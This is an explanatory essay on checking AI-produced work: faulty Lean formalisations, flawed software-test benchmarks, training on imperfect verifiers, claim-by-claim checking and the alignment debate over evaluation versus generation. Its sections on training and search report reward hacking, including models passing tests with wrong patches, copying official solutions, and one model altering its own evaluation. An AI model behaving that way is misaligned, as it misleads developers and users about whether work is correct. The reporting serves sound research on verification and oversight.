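A mistake that makes a formal statement weaker than intended is more dangerous than one that makes it false. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The statement compiles, but no proof of it will, so the loop fails to find an answer and sooner or later someone looks for the reason. If the statement is too weak, the proof gets easier and nothing looks wrong.

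A search will therefore tend to find the weak statements first. Suppose people formalise 1,000 open conjectures and accidentally make 20 of them easy. If a model proves all 20 and also 1% of the other 980, two thirds of its 30 successes are worthless. This is the precision problem again, with a sound kernel. (It has a cheap partial remedy, which is to reread the 30 statements that now have proofs.)

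*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, solved a formal version of Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Their own audit covered five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. With copies and revised versions included, there were 13 datasets and about 10,000 problems. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 warnings, of which 1,518 concerned division by zero and 796 concerned subtraction of natural numbers. A warning means only that the checker could not rule out a mistake, and the same mistake can appear in several copies, so the warnings do not show that half the problems are faulty.

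Machine-checkable evidence confirmed 398 of the findings. One collection, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of these, mostly because its files contained axioms that a prover could cite instead of proving anything. Other confirmed findings include statements with counterexamples and statements whose assumptions contradict each other. In a problem about repeating patterns, for example, the formal statement assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of the pattern. But its definition made 0 a period of every pattern, so no pattern could meet the assumption, and any conclusion followed from it.

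Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with confirmed faults, and two provers solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another collection, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the scores.

Automatic checkers can't determine whether a statement captures the intended problem, so the researchers also used language models to check this. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Its results are useful for deciding which statements a person should read first, but not for certifying that the rest are correct.

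Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, separated the first two questions in a single audit. They examined 635 published proofs by two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. All of them passed the kernel, although 11 also required trusting Lean's compiler. But a score based on text similarity marked 15.2% of the statements in one of DeepSeek's test sets as not matching the original problems. Human experts had found a rate within 1.2 percentage points of this, though they may not have rejected the same statements. A third system's "released proofs" were the problem statements with placeholders instead of proofs.

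### A challenge that failed

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to Connes' rigidity conjecture, backed by 37,000 lines of Lean. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Every group has an associated algebra, and Alain Connes conjectured that this algebra determines the group if the group meets two technical conditions. OpenAI constructed different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra.

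A day later, J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas objected that one of these groups met neither condition. 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, explained that Nielsen suspected the Lean definitions differed from the usual ones, or the group in the code was not the one OpenAI described, but did not allege an error in the kernel. In the abstract of the objection, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, Nielsen called the disproof "invalid" and said the conjecture remained open.

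Nielsen had also written both objections in Lean, and they compiled. If both sides' proofs were valid, they could not be about the same group with the same definitions, so the kernel's check could not settle the dispute.

The conjecture turned out to be false in any case. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gave a different counterexample, found mainly by AI models under Zhou's guidance. A draft proof was complete before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou also presents OpenAI's construction as correct and explains why its groups differ. In the basic pair, one group has an element that first returns to the starting point after four repetitions, and the other has no such element. The reference site MathWorld also treats OpenAI's examples as established. So the objection seems to have been about a group OpenAI had not built.

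Reviewers can misread the written mathematics before they reach the Lean code. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed serious error in the main results of the August release. One earlier criticism was based on a formula in which PDF software had dropped the bar over a symbol. The bar meant "not", so the formula showed the probability of success instead of the probability of failure.

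### When the written proof differs from the formal one

The third question matters to anyone who wants to learn from a proof or reuse its intermediate results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a small example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A wrong proof factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The check confirmed the theorem but did not test the argument they had supplied.

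The usual procedure makes this likely. The AI uses the written proof as a guide and rewrites the formal proof until Lean accepts it. If the written proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

The main case is OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. A second estimate differs from its Lean counterpart in form and proof. Lean therefore hasn't confirmed these two steps as written, although it has confirmed the theorem they were meant to support.

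Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. They dispute whether the Lean check can serve as a review of the paper, and on the evidence of these two estimates, it cannot.

*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) uses their example to distinguish comparing two statements from comparing two proofs. To compare statements, one matches their assumptions and conclusions. Comparing proofs is much harder because it also requires matching the structure of the arguments, but this is unnecessary for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true.

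### What the computability theorem rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in general. Suppose a textbook gives an equation containing a number n and nine unknowns. The textbook defines n₀ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n₀ + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivially true if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no n₀, so r is undefined and, by their standard, a faithful translator must refuse to translate.

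To do this for every such equation, the translator would have to decide whether n₀ exists. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a general method of deciding whether such equations have solutions, shows that for every computer program, there is an equation of this kind that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. So n₀ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. No program can decide that in general, even with a device that reveals whether any given program stops on any given input. Such a device could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if the program stops on all of them, the testing never ends. More complicated definitions make the problem harder still, without limit.

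Lean doesn't detect when a translator guesses. For the simpler equation x + y − n = 0, r is undefined because there is always a solution, x = n and y = 0. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so a translation that uses this function gets r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

The theorem rules out a translator that always answers and is never wrong on any text in an infinite family, but not one that sometimes abstains. The halting problem sets a similar limit on programs that analyse other programs, yet people routinely prove that particular programs stop.

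The argument also depends on what counts as a faithful translation. A translator could write "n₀ exists, and (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", and leave the prover to show that n₀ exists. That seems a fair rendering of the textbook, and the translator can write it without knowing whether it is true, just as a human reader can understand the remark without knowing. The hard part is deciding whether the textbook's hidden assumption holds, which is a problem of mathematics rather than translation.

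The theorem has no practical consequence for a single short statement. A reader who knows how Lean subtracts can work out in a minute whether "p − (q + 2) = 0" expresses the twin prime conjecture in Lean. Experts can still make mistakes, but the theorem does not predict how often.

Bastounis and colleagues give more worrying evidence from practice. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one of the books were done, but a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, could not find one without a fatal error. Another user found that the proved part of an algebraic geometry book consisted of results already in Mathlib.

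### How much is left to read

If the formal proof is valid, a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the proof and read the statement and its definitions. For OpenAI's ten results of August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The difference is even greater for Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes a few lines of Lean to state and 13 million lines to prove in Anthropic's formal proof.

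Authors can make this reading easier. *A Sharp Local-Question Threshold for GHZ-Equatorial Completeness in Four-Player XOR Games* (2026) includes a table that marks whether each Lean theorem matches the written result directly, only supports it, covers part of it or takes a different approach. The tool in *PaperFormalizer* (2026) places every assumption of the Lean theorem beside the matching phrase in the paper and marks those the paper doesn't state. An author can then approve the statement one assumption at a time without reading the proof, which in the tool's example is part of about 26,000 lines of code.

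Reading the formal statement is no longer a short task when it uses concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet define. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the indivisible building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

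Buzzard considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that its statement is right. Under the theorem, every finite simple group is on a given list. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But a definition that is too broad would put extra groups on the list, and the theorem would still be true, only weaker. Someone can catch this mistake by proving known facts about each definition, such as how many elements the group it defines has.

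A definition needs this checking only once if it goes into a shared library, where later statements can use it. But Bastounis and colleagues warn that a single mistranslated statement in Mathlib, one such library, could undermine every result that builds on it.

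## Software tests, and models trained to pass them

Most software has no formal statement of what it should do. Programmers instead write test suites, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests take little compute and run automatically, so they are the usual verifier for AI-written code. But a test suite specifies what a program should do only on the chosen inputs, so wrong code can pass every test.

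Suppose a function should decide whether a year is a leap year, and the tests require "no" for 2023 and "yes" for 2000 and 2024. A program that only checks for divisibility by 4 passes these tests, although it is wrong about 1900. Tests can also be too strict. If one of them requires the message "Year must be positive" for bad input, a correct program that prints "Invalid year" fails.

Running the same tests again would not expose the leap-year mistake, but new inputs might. The program is wrong for three years in every 400, so a test of 100 randomly chosen years misses the mistake 47% of the time, and a test of 1,000 misses it about 0.05% of the time. Someone still has to know the right answer for each year tested, which is easy for a calendar but often the hardest part of testing a large program.

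### Unstable and over-specific tests

While measuring coverage in 2024, Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, had tests that could give different verdicts on the same code. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The official fixes sort the elements, but some AI-written fixes did not, so they passed only when the elements happened to come out in the expected order.

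The other case was CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems that comes with solutions known to be correct. On 35 of 122 problems, some of these solutions failed the tests. Some problems allowed several correct outputs, but the tests accepted only one. Other tests used invalid inputs, such as zero where the problem required a positive number.

Unstable tests are risky in a loop that can submit the same program more than once. If a wrong program passes on 10% of runs, it has an 88% chance of being accepted within 20 submissions. Over-specific tests lower τ, the chance that a correct answer passes. Because test suites also accept some wrong programs, a lower τ also reduces precision.

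### How many passing patches are wrong

SWE-bench and its successors take their tasks from issues that open-source projects have already resolved. The model gets the description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a change to the code). The patched code should pass the tests that failed before the official fix, and still pass those that already passed. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which software engineers screened in 2024.

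Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong depend heavily on the standard used to judge them. *UTBoost* (2025) found 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified that had been marked as passing because a program misread the test output. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect.

*SWE-Proof* used a stricter check. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches that passed the official tests on 425 of the 500 tasks. For each of these patches, an AI auditor looked for a test that the official fix would pass and the patch would fail. It found one for 134 patches, or nearly a third. Not all of these 134 patches are wrong, since a patch can differ from the official fix in ways that don't matter.

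Stronger tests can still misjudge patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests that reach neglected parts of the changed code, and others that catch patches deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reports a hand review of 60 patches, all for the web framework Django, that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. Eight were correct, and seven of those had failed because a new test required an unstated detail of the official fix, such as the name of a helper function. Of 30 patches that passed both sets of tests, three were wrong.

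Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, also care about more than correct behaviour. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. The adjustment is large because they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had already merged. Some of their objections concerned style or project conventions, so a rejected patch may still work. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback.

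### How many tests are faulty

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In one case, the tests import a function called "get_annotation" that does not appear in the issue description, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another, the official fix resolved three issues and the tests checked all three, but the model saw the description of only one.

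On such tasks τ is close to zero for anyone who has not seen the official fix, so a model that passes may have memorized it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a required parameter memorized from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that check too little. Many other tests were too strict, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one that expected two spaces where the instructions asked for one.

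*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, so these figures don't mean that two thirds of the old grades were wrong. AI agents flagged 200 tasks for closer review, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on them, or about two hours per task. When an engineer corrected an instruction, a colleague who had never seen the task had to solve it using only the new text.

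Some of the discarded tasks had tests that checked almost nothing. For one new storage feature, functions that did nothing would have passed. Other tasks had instructions that left out only a small detail. In one, the hidden test required the name of an application without its ".app" ending, but the instructions didn't mention this. No system had solved that task before, and all five solved it once the instructions included the detail. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks.

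### An AI verifier with no second attempt

Using an AI judge alongside the tests, or in place of them, does not always help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analysed data in which an AI verifier rejected about 23% of the correct patches and cut the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved in one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%.

With one attempt, a verifier can only lower the number of issues solved, but with more attempts it can help. On this data, the best policy was to use no verifier with one attempt, a lenient pass mark with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

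For a single attempt, the filter's value depends on how much harm a wrong patch does. If the filter also blocks half of the wrong patches, then out of 1,000 issues it loses 74 correct patches and stops about 338 wrong ones. It is then worth using if a wrong patch does more than 22% as much harm as a correct one does good. A system that installs patches automatically needs the filter, but a developer who reads every patch anyway might prefer to see them all.

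### Training on the verifier's verdicts

Developers also use tests to train models, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Wrong answers that pass the tests therefore become more likely too.

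Suppose that at first 20% of the model's answers to a problem are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the tests, and 75% fail. If training removes the failing answers and leaves the ratio of the other two unchanged, 80% of the answers will be correct and 20% will be wrong but pass. The model is much better, but f, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, has risen from about 6% to 100%, because the only wrong answers left are those the tests miss. A value of f measured before training does not predict this rise.

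Random errors do less damage. Training compares answers with the group's average, so learning depends on how much more reward a correct answer earns than a wrong one, on average τ − f. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, in its model of training, wrong answers die out if τ is greater than f and take over if τ is smaller. With τ = 0.7 and f = 0.4, the model should still learn, but more slowly.

Unlike random errors in test results, a gap in a test suite lets the same wrong program pass every time. That program earns the same reward as a correct one, so training does not favor the correct program. If the wrong one is easier to write, the model may learn to produce it instead. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studied randomly reversed test results and notes that its experiments do not cover such persistent gaps.

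In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than how often it makes errors. In one study, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, the verifier wrongly rewarded any answer with a certain superficial feature, and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Models did not exploit a similar flaw that was rewarded only half the time. Models also vary in how well they tolerate random errors, and one Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

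The flaws in that study were deliberate. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied ordinary gaps in test coverage by training small models on 250 Python exercises. One version of each model earned rewards from the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other from a different set of about 105 per exercise. In the main experiment, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new exercises.

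Wrong programs that passed the weak tests did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the stronger tests and found that only 48% were wrong. These results are reassuring about small gaps, but the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for only 400 steps. A more capable model might reach gaps that these did not.

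### Passing without solving

Larger systems sometimes pass tests without solving the task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded runs from the training data of one coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the official fix in a case that the issue describes. A model trained on such patches learns from them as if they were correct.

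Wrong patches that pass the tests are easier to find when someone deliberately looks for them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an AI attacker found such a patch for 18.4% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks with a single attempt, and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. Dan and colleagues report that a leading model copied the official solution from the internet on 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it had apparently solved. With access to the site it had copied from blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. Gupta and Joshi also describe an extreme case, a training experiment in which a model could alter its own evaluation. The model ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its answers were correct.

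Better isolation prevents some false passes. Dan and colleagues cut off the agent's internet access and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the software, so that other changes to the test machine could not affect the result. Some patches that had passed then failed. Isolation doesn't catch a false solution inside the patch, so they also inspected the patches.

Changing the reward can also reduce cheating. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles in a setting where they could interfere with the grading. An answer earned credit for passing the check, and more if a second model could not tell it from a human demonstration. Cheating rose briefly early in training and then fell to almost zero, while accuracy came close to what training with a reliable reward achieved. This approach needs human examples, and an unusual but correct solution may lose credit for not looking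 human.

Developers can also monitor how a model reached its answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that checks where an agent got its information during training and corrects the reward when a success seems to depend on a shortcut. Developers also need to update learned verifiers. Reddy M and Karmakar used a model's predicted scores for programs as the reward. When they left the model unchanged, its predicted scores rose while the true scores fell by 90%. Regularly retraining it with results from running a tenth of the programs left the true scores six times as high.

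### Search guided by an evaluator

A search can exploit flaws in an evaluator even if the model's parameters never change. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Mathematicians who applied it to dozens of problems reported that it sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of finding a real solution. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only a grid of points, the search may find a function that dips below zero between those points.

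This is an old problem in automatic program repair. Long and Rinard analysed two earlier repair tools and found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude (recounted in Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*). They also found that letting the tools consider more kinds of patch could reduce the number of correct repairs, because the tools stopped at an early passing patch and a larger search included more wrong patches that passed.

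One remedy is to use a fast evaluator during the search and an exact check on the few candidates that survive. The exact check can be much slower because it runs so rarely. For the function above, it would have to prove that the function is positive between the grid points as well.

### Stronger tests and what they cost

Hidden tests keep a model from tailoring its code to the examples, but only if their results aren't used to generate or select the code. If a developer retries until the hidden tests pass, those tests have become the verifier, and the final answer needs another check. Wu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which tests influenced the choice of a patch and which they kept for the final assessment.

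AI models can write many additional tests, but these tests have errors too. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the official fix. Such tests are easy to filter out by running every new test on the official fix, but this check doesn't remove tests that only the official fix can pass.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) uses a stricter filter. It turns inputs that exposed a wrong patch into new tests, and keeps a test only if the official fix and every patch not labelled wrong also pass it. This left 493 tests for 143 tasks. Two of the researchers then reviewed 15 patches that the method had labelled wrong, without knowing the labels. One agreed with the method on 10 patches and the other on 12.

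*SWEPatchTest* (2026) scores test suites on whether they accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones, using 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. But the official tests determine which patches count as correct, so a suite loses points for rejecting a faulty patch that those tests accept.

Property-based tests don't need an expected output for every input. The programmer states a rule that should always hold, and a program checks it on many generated inputs. For a sorting function, the output should be in order and contain exactly the same elements as the input. Without the second requirement, a function that always returned an empty list would pass. If 100,000 random inputs produce no violation, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at 0.003%, but only for inputs drawn in the same way.

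### Code with a machine-checked proof

A formal proof can cover every input the specification allows. SWE-Proof provides formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one task, a plotting program sometimes cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's borders from too few points. The specification requires the borders to form a box that contains every point, with each side touching at least one. If it required only that the box contain every point, code that always returned an enormous box would satisfy it.

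In this setting, the agent writes its fix twice, once as an ordinary Python patch and once in a language that a verifier can check. The verifier confirms that the second version meets the specification. SWE-Proof tested Opus 4.8 with three such verifiers, and the ranges below span the results from the three. The two columns come from separate runs.

| What the agent worked from | Passed the hidden tests | Passed the tests and the proof check |
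|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% | – |
| A formal specification it wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |

With a correct specification, Opus 4.8 usually succeeded at both the code and the proof. But the benchmark's builders produced these specifications with access to the official fix, which a developer facing a new bug doesn't have. When the agent had to write its own specification, it solved no more issues than it did without one.

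AI auditors judged the specifications separately and accepted only 56% of those Opus 4.8 wrote. Most of the rejected specifications covered too few of the functions involved, so the proof was valid but left part of the required behaviour unchecked. Even among the issues the agent solved, about half of its specifications failed the audit.

The proof also relies on assumptions that no verifier can check. One is that the Python patch users run matches the version the proof covers, which is written in the verifier's language. AI auditors have to judge whether the two match. The other assumptions are about the existing functions that the new code calls. SWE-Proof tests these assumptions on many inputs but doesn't prove them.

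The same method produced a complete specification and proof for 242 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the other 24 only involved renaming or moving code, which leaves nothing for a specification of inputs and outputs to describe.

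## Open-ended answers without a complete check

Many requests to AI models come with neither tests nor a specification. People ask for research reports, career advice, business plans, or an assessment of whether an AI system is safe. They can read the answer and criticise it, but no procedure decides whether it is correct, so the generate-and-check loop has no reliable signal for when to stop.

### Why the check is missing

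Some questions have no agreed definition of a correct answer. A comment under John Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) gives the example of choosing the fridge that best serves the buyer's long-term values. The buyer can't write down a test for this, because neither what people say they want nor what they buy matches their values exactly.

Answers to vague questions can still be easy to judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recognising a bus in a picture, which people do reliably even though they can't say precisely what makes it a bus. Tasks are difficult when they lack clear criteria and people also make systematic errors in judging them.

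Other answers can't be checked until later. Nobody knows today whether a pension plan will turn out well. Even waiting doesn't always help. In another example from the same comment, 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product, and the product fails. Finding out whether a particular worker did the job properly would be a large project in itself.

Checking an answer can also take as much work as producing it. A reader of a medical paper can look for signs of invented data, but finding out whether the result holds may require repeating the study.

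Finally, a good report should leave out nothing important, which is a universal claim like "this program has no bugs".

These obstacles need different remedies, because more money helps when a check is merely expensive but not when nobody has defined the question.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A verifier can often check parts of a report even when it can't check the whole. If a report on a medicine states that a trial had 300 participants, the verifier can check this against the published trial. The loop then runs on each claim separately. The generator supplies a claim and a source, the verifier checks whether the source supports the claim, and the generator rewrites or deletes the claims that fail.

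In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much less work such checking can take than finding an answer. They used BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. One question asks for a 1992 video game from a series whose first game appeared in a famous record book and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. A model may have to try many candidates to find the game, but it can check each candidate just by looking up the conditions.

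The table gives the average number of tool calls (mostly web searches) that three models needed on BrowseComp and on GAIA, a benchmark with easier searches.

| Model | BrowseComp, finding | BrowseComp, checking | GAIA, finding | GAIA, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

On BrowseComp, checking an answer took GLM-4.5 about a quarter as many calls as finding one. On GAIA, K2 saved almost nothing by checking an answer instead of searching again.

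Checking answers also improved accuracy more than running extra searches did. A majority vote over eight searches by GLM-4.5 was right 35.7% of the time. Running 32 searches instead took about 560 more calls and raised this to 40.8%. Checking the eight existing answers took only about 100 more calls, and a vote weighted by the verifier's confidence was then right 45% of the time. The test used only 100 questions, so the accuracies are rough, but the difference in the number of calls is large.

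BrowseComp questions suit this method because they list the conditions the answer must meet, but a research report has no such list. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that prose makes scientific claims laborious to check, because each reader has to pick out the main claims, find the evidence for them, work out the unstated assumptions, and decide whether the evidence supports the claims.

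Ma proposes that authors publish each paper with a "blueprint", a network of claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions joined by links such as "supports" and "contradicts". A reader could then check one link at a time. Ma has built a prototype, which is intended to make papers easier to inspect, not to certify their conclusions. Automated checkers can't yet take over the checking, because they miss far too many serious errors in manuscripts in the benchmarks Ma cites.

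Even accurate checks of single claims give a weak guarantee for a long report. Suppose a report contains 40 claims, and each claim that passed the check has a 98% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 claims are correct is 0.98^40, or about 45%. For a 95% chance that the whole report is correct, each claim would need a 99.87% chance of being correct.

Errors are often not independent, because several claims may come from the same bad source. The whole report would be correct 98% of the time if the errors always occurred together, but only 20% of the time if no two ever did. In every case, the report contains 0.8 wrong claims on average.

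A claim can also match a source that is wrong, and correct claims can lead to a wrong conclusion. Checking claims also doesn't reveal omissions. A report could make 40 accurate claims about a medicine's benefits and leave out that it damages the liver. Strict checking can even cause omissions, because the generator may delete a true warning that was hard to find a source for. It helps to list in advance what the report must cover, such as side effects and interactions with other medicines, but this only catches omissions that the list's author thought of.

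### Abstaining or asking for a better check

A report can mark claims as unconfirmed instead of deleting them, which is a form of abstention. When a cheap check is inconclusive, the system can also pass the answer to a more reliable and more expensive check, such as review by a specialist.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to use an expensive check. A cheap verifier first scores each answer. The system accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower threshold, and sends the rest to the expensive check.

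The method adjusts the thresholds as it runs. Suppose the user wants the system to accept at most 5% of wrong answers. When the stronger check finds a wrong answer that scored above the upper threshold, the method raises that threshold by 0.95 of a small step. When it finds a wrong answer that scored below the upper threshold, the method reduces that threshold by 0.05 of a step. One rise balances 19 falls, so the upper threshold settles where about one wrong answer in 20 scores above it. The method adjusts the lower threshold in the same way to limit how many correct answers the system rejects.

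The system sends the uncertain answers to the expensive check, along with a small random sample of the answers it accepted or rejected. Without this sample, it could not detect wrong answers among those it accepted. If it samples one accepted answer in ten, each sampled result counts ten times. Hajihashemi and Shen prove limits on both kinds of error, even if the questions get harder over time. Their method also learns which of several cheap verifiers to use.

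Suppose a cheap check costs 10 cents and a specialist's review costs 50 euros. Out of 1,000 answers, 15% are uncertain, and the specialist reviews those plus a random 5% of the rest. That makes about 193 reviews and costs about 9,700 euros in total, compared with 50,000 euros if the specialist reviews everything. If the budget runs out before the specialist has reviewed all the uncertain answers, the system should return "no answer" for the remaining ones.

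The limit applies to f, the share of wrong answers that the system accepts, so precision still depends on the generator.

The method also assumes that the expensive check is always right. Hajihashemi and Shen tested it on mathematics, logic and factual questions, which have known answers. For a business plan, the best available check is an expert's opinion, so the guarantee covers only how often the system accepts a plan the expert would have rejected.

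Expert time may also become scarce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that this scarcity will limit how much useful work AI can do, because AI makes work cheaper to produce while checking it still takes human hours. In the paper's theoretical model, companies then have an incentive to use unchecked work. Automating junior jobs makes the shortage worse, because people become experts partly by doing those jobs.

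### Is evaluating work easier than producing it?

The same question matters for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If people can evaluate work they couldn't have produced, they may be able to oversee systems more capable than themselves, and even have those systems do alignment research.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when OpenAI was pursuing that approach, Jan Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. Companies judge employees in much less time than the employees spend working. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei adds the example of Instagram, which took engineers years to build, although anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

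Leike's closest comparison to alignment research is reviewing papers for NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Even so, two separate committees made the same decision on 77% of papers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree and both be wrong.

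Leike also gives a mathematical argument, based on the classes P and NP. P contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. But problems in NP have easily checked certificates by definition, so P ≠ NP doesn't imply that a task such as writing a safety plan has such certificates.

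Producing something can also be easier than checking it. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Defenders of Leike's principle can reply that the checker may refuse the product alone and insist on seeing the two primes. This works whenever the generator can supply such a certificate.

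The fridge example raises a more basic problem for the comparison with NP. A computational problem has an exact definition, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe, but nobody can describe a computation that would find the best fridge for a person's values, however long it ran. The comparison therefore applies only to the parts of alignment research that someone can define precisely.

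Wentworth argues from everyday life that checking is hard, and expects that close research into almost any household object would reveal flaws that its owner never noticed but would have paid to avoid. These flaws don't affect sales, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects alignment work done by AI to disappoint in the same way, because people don't know what to look for.

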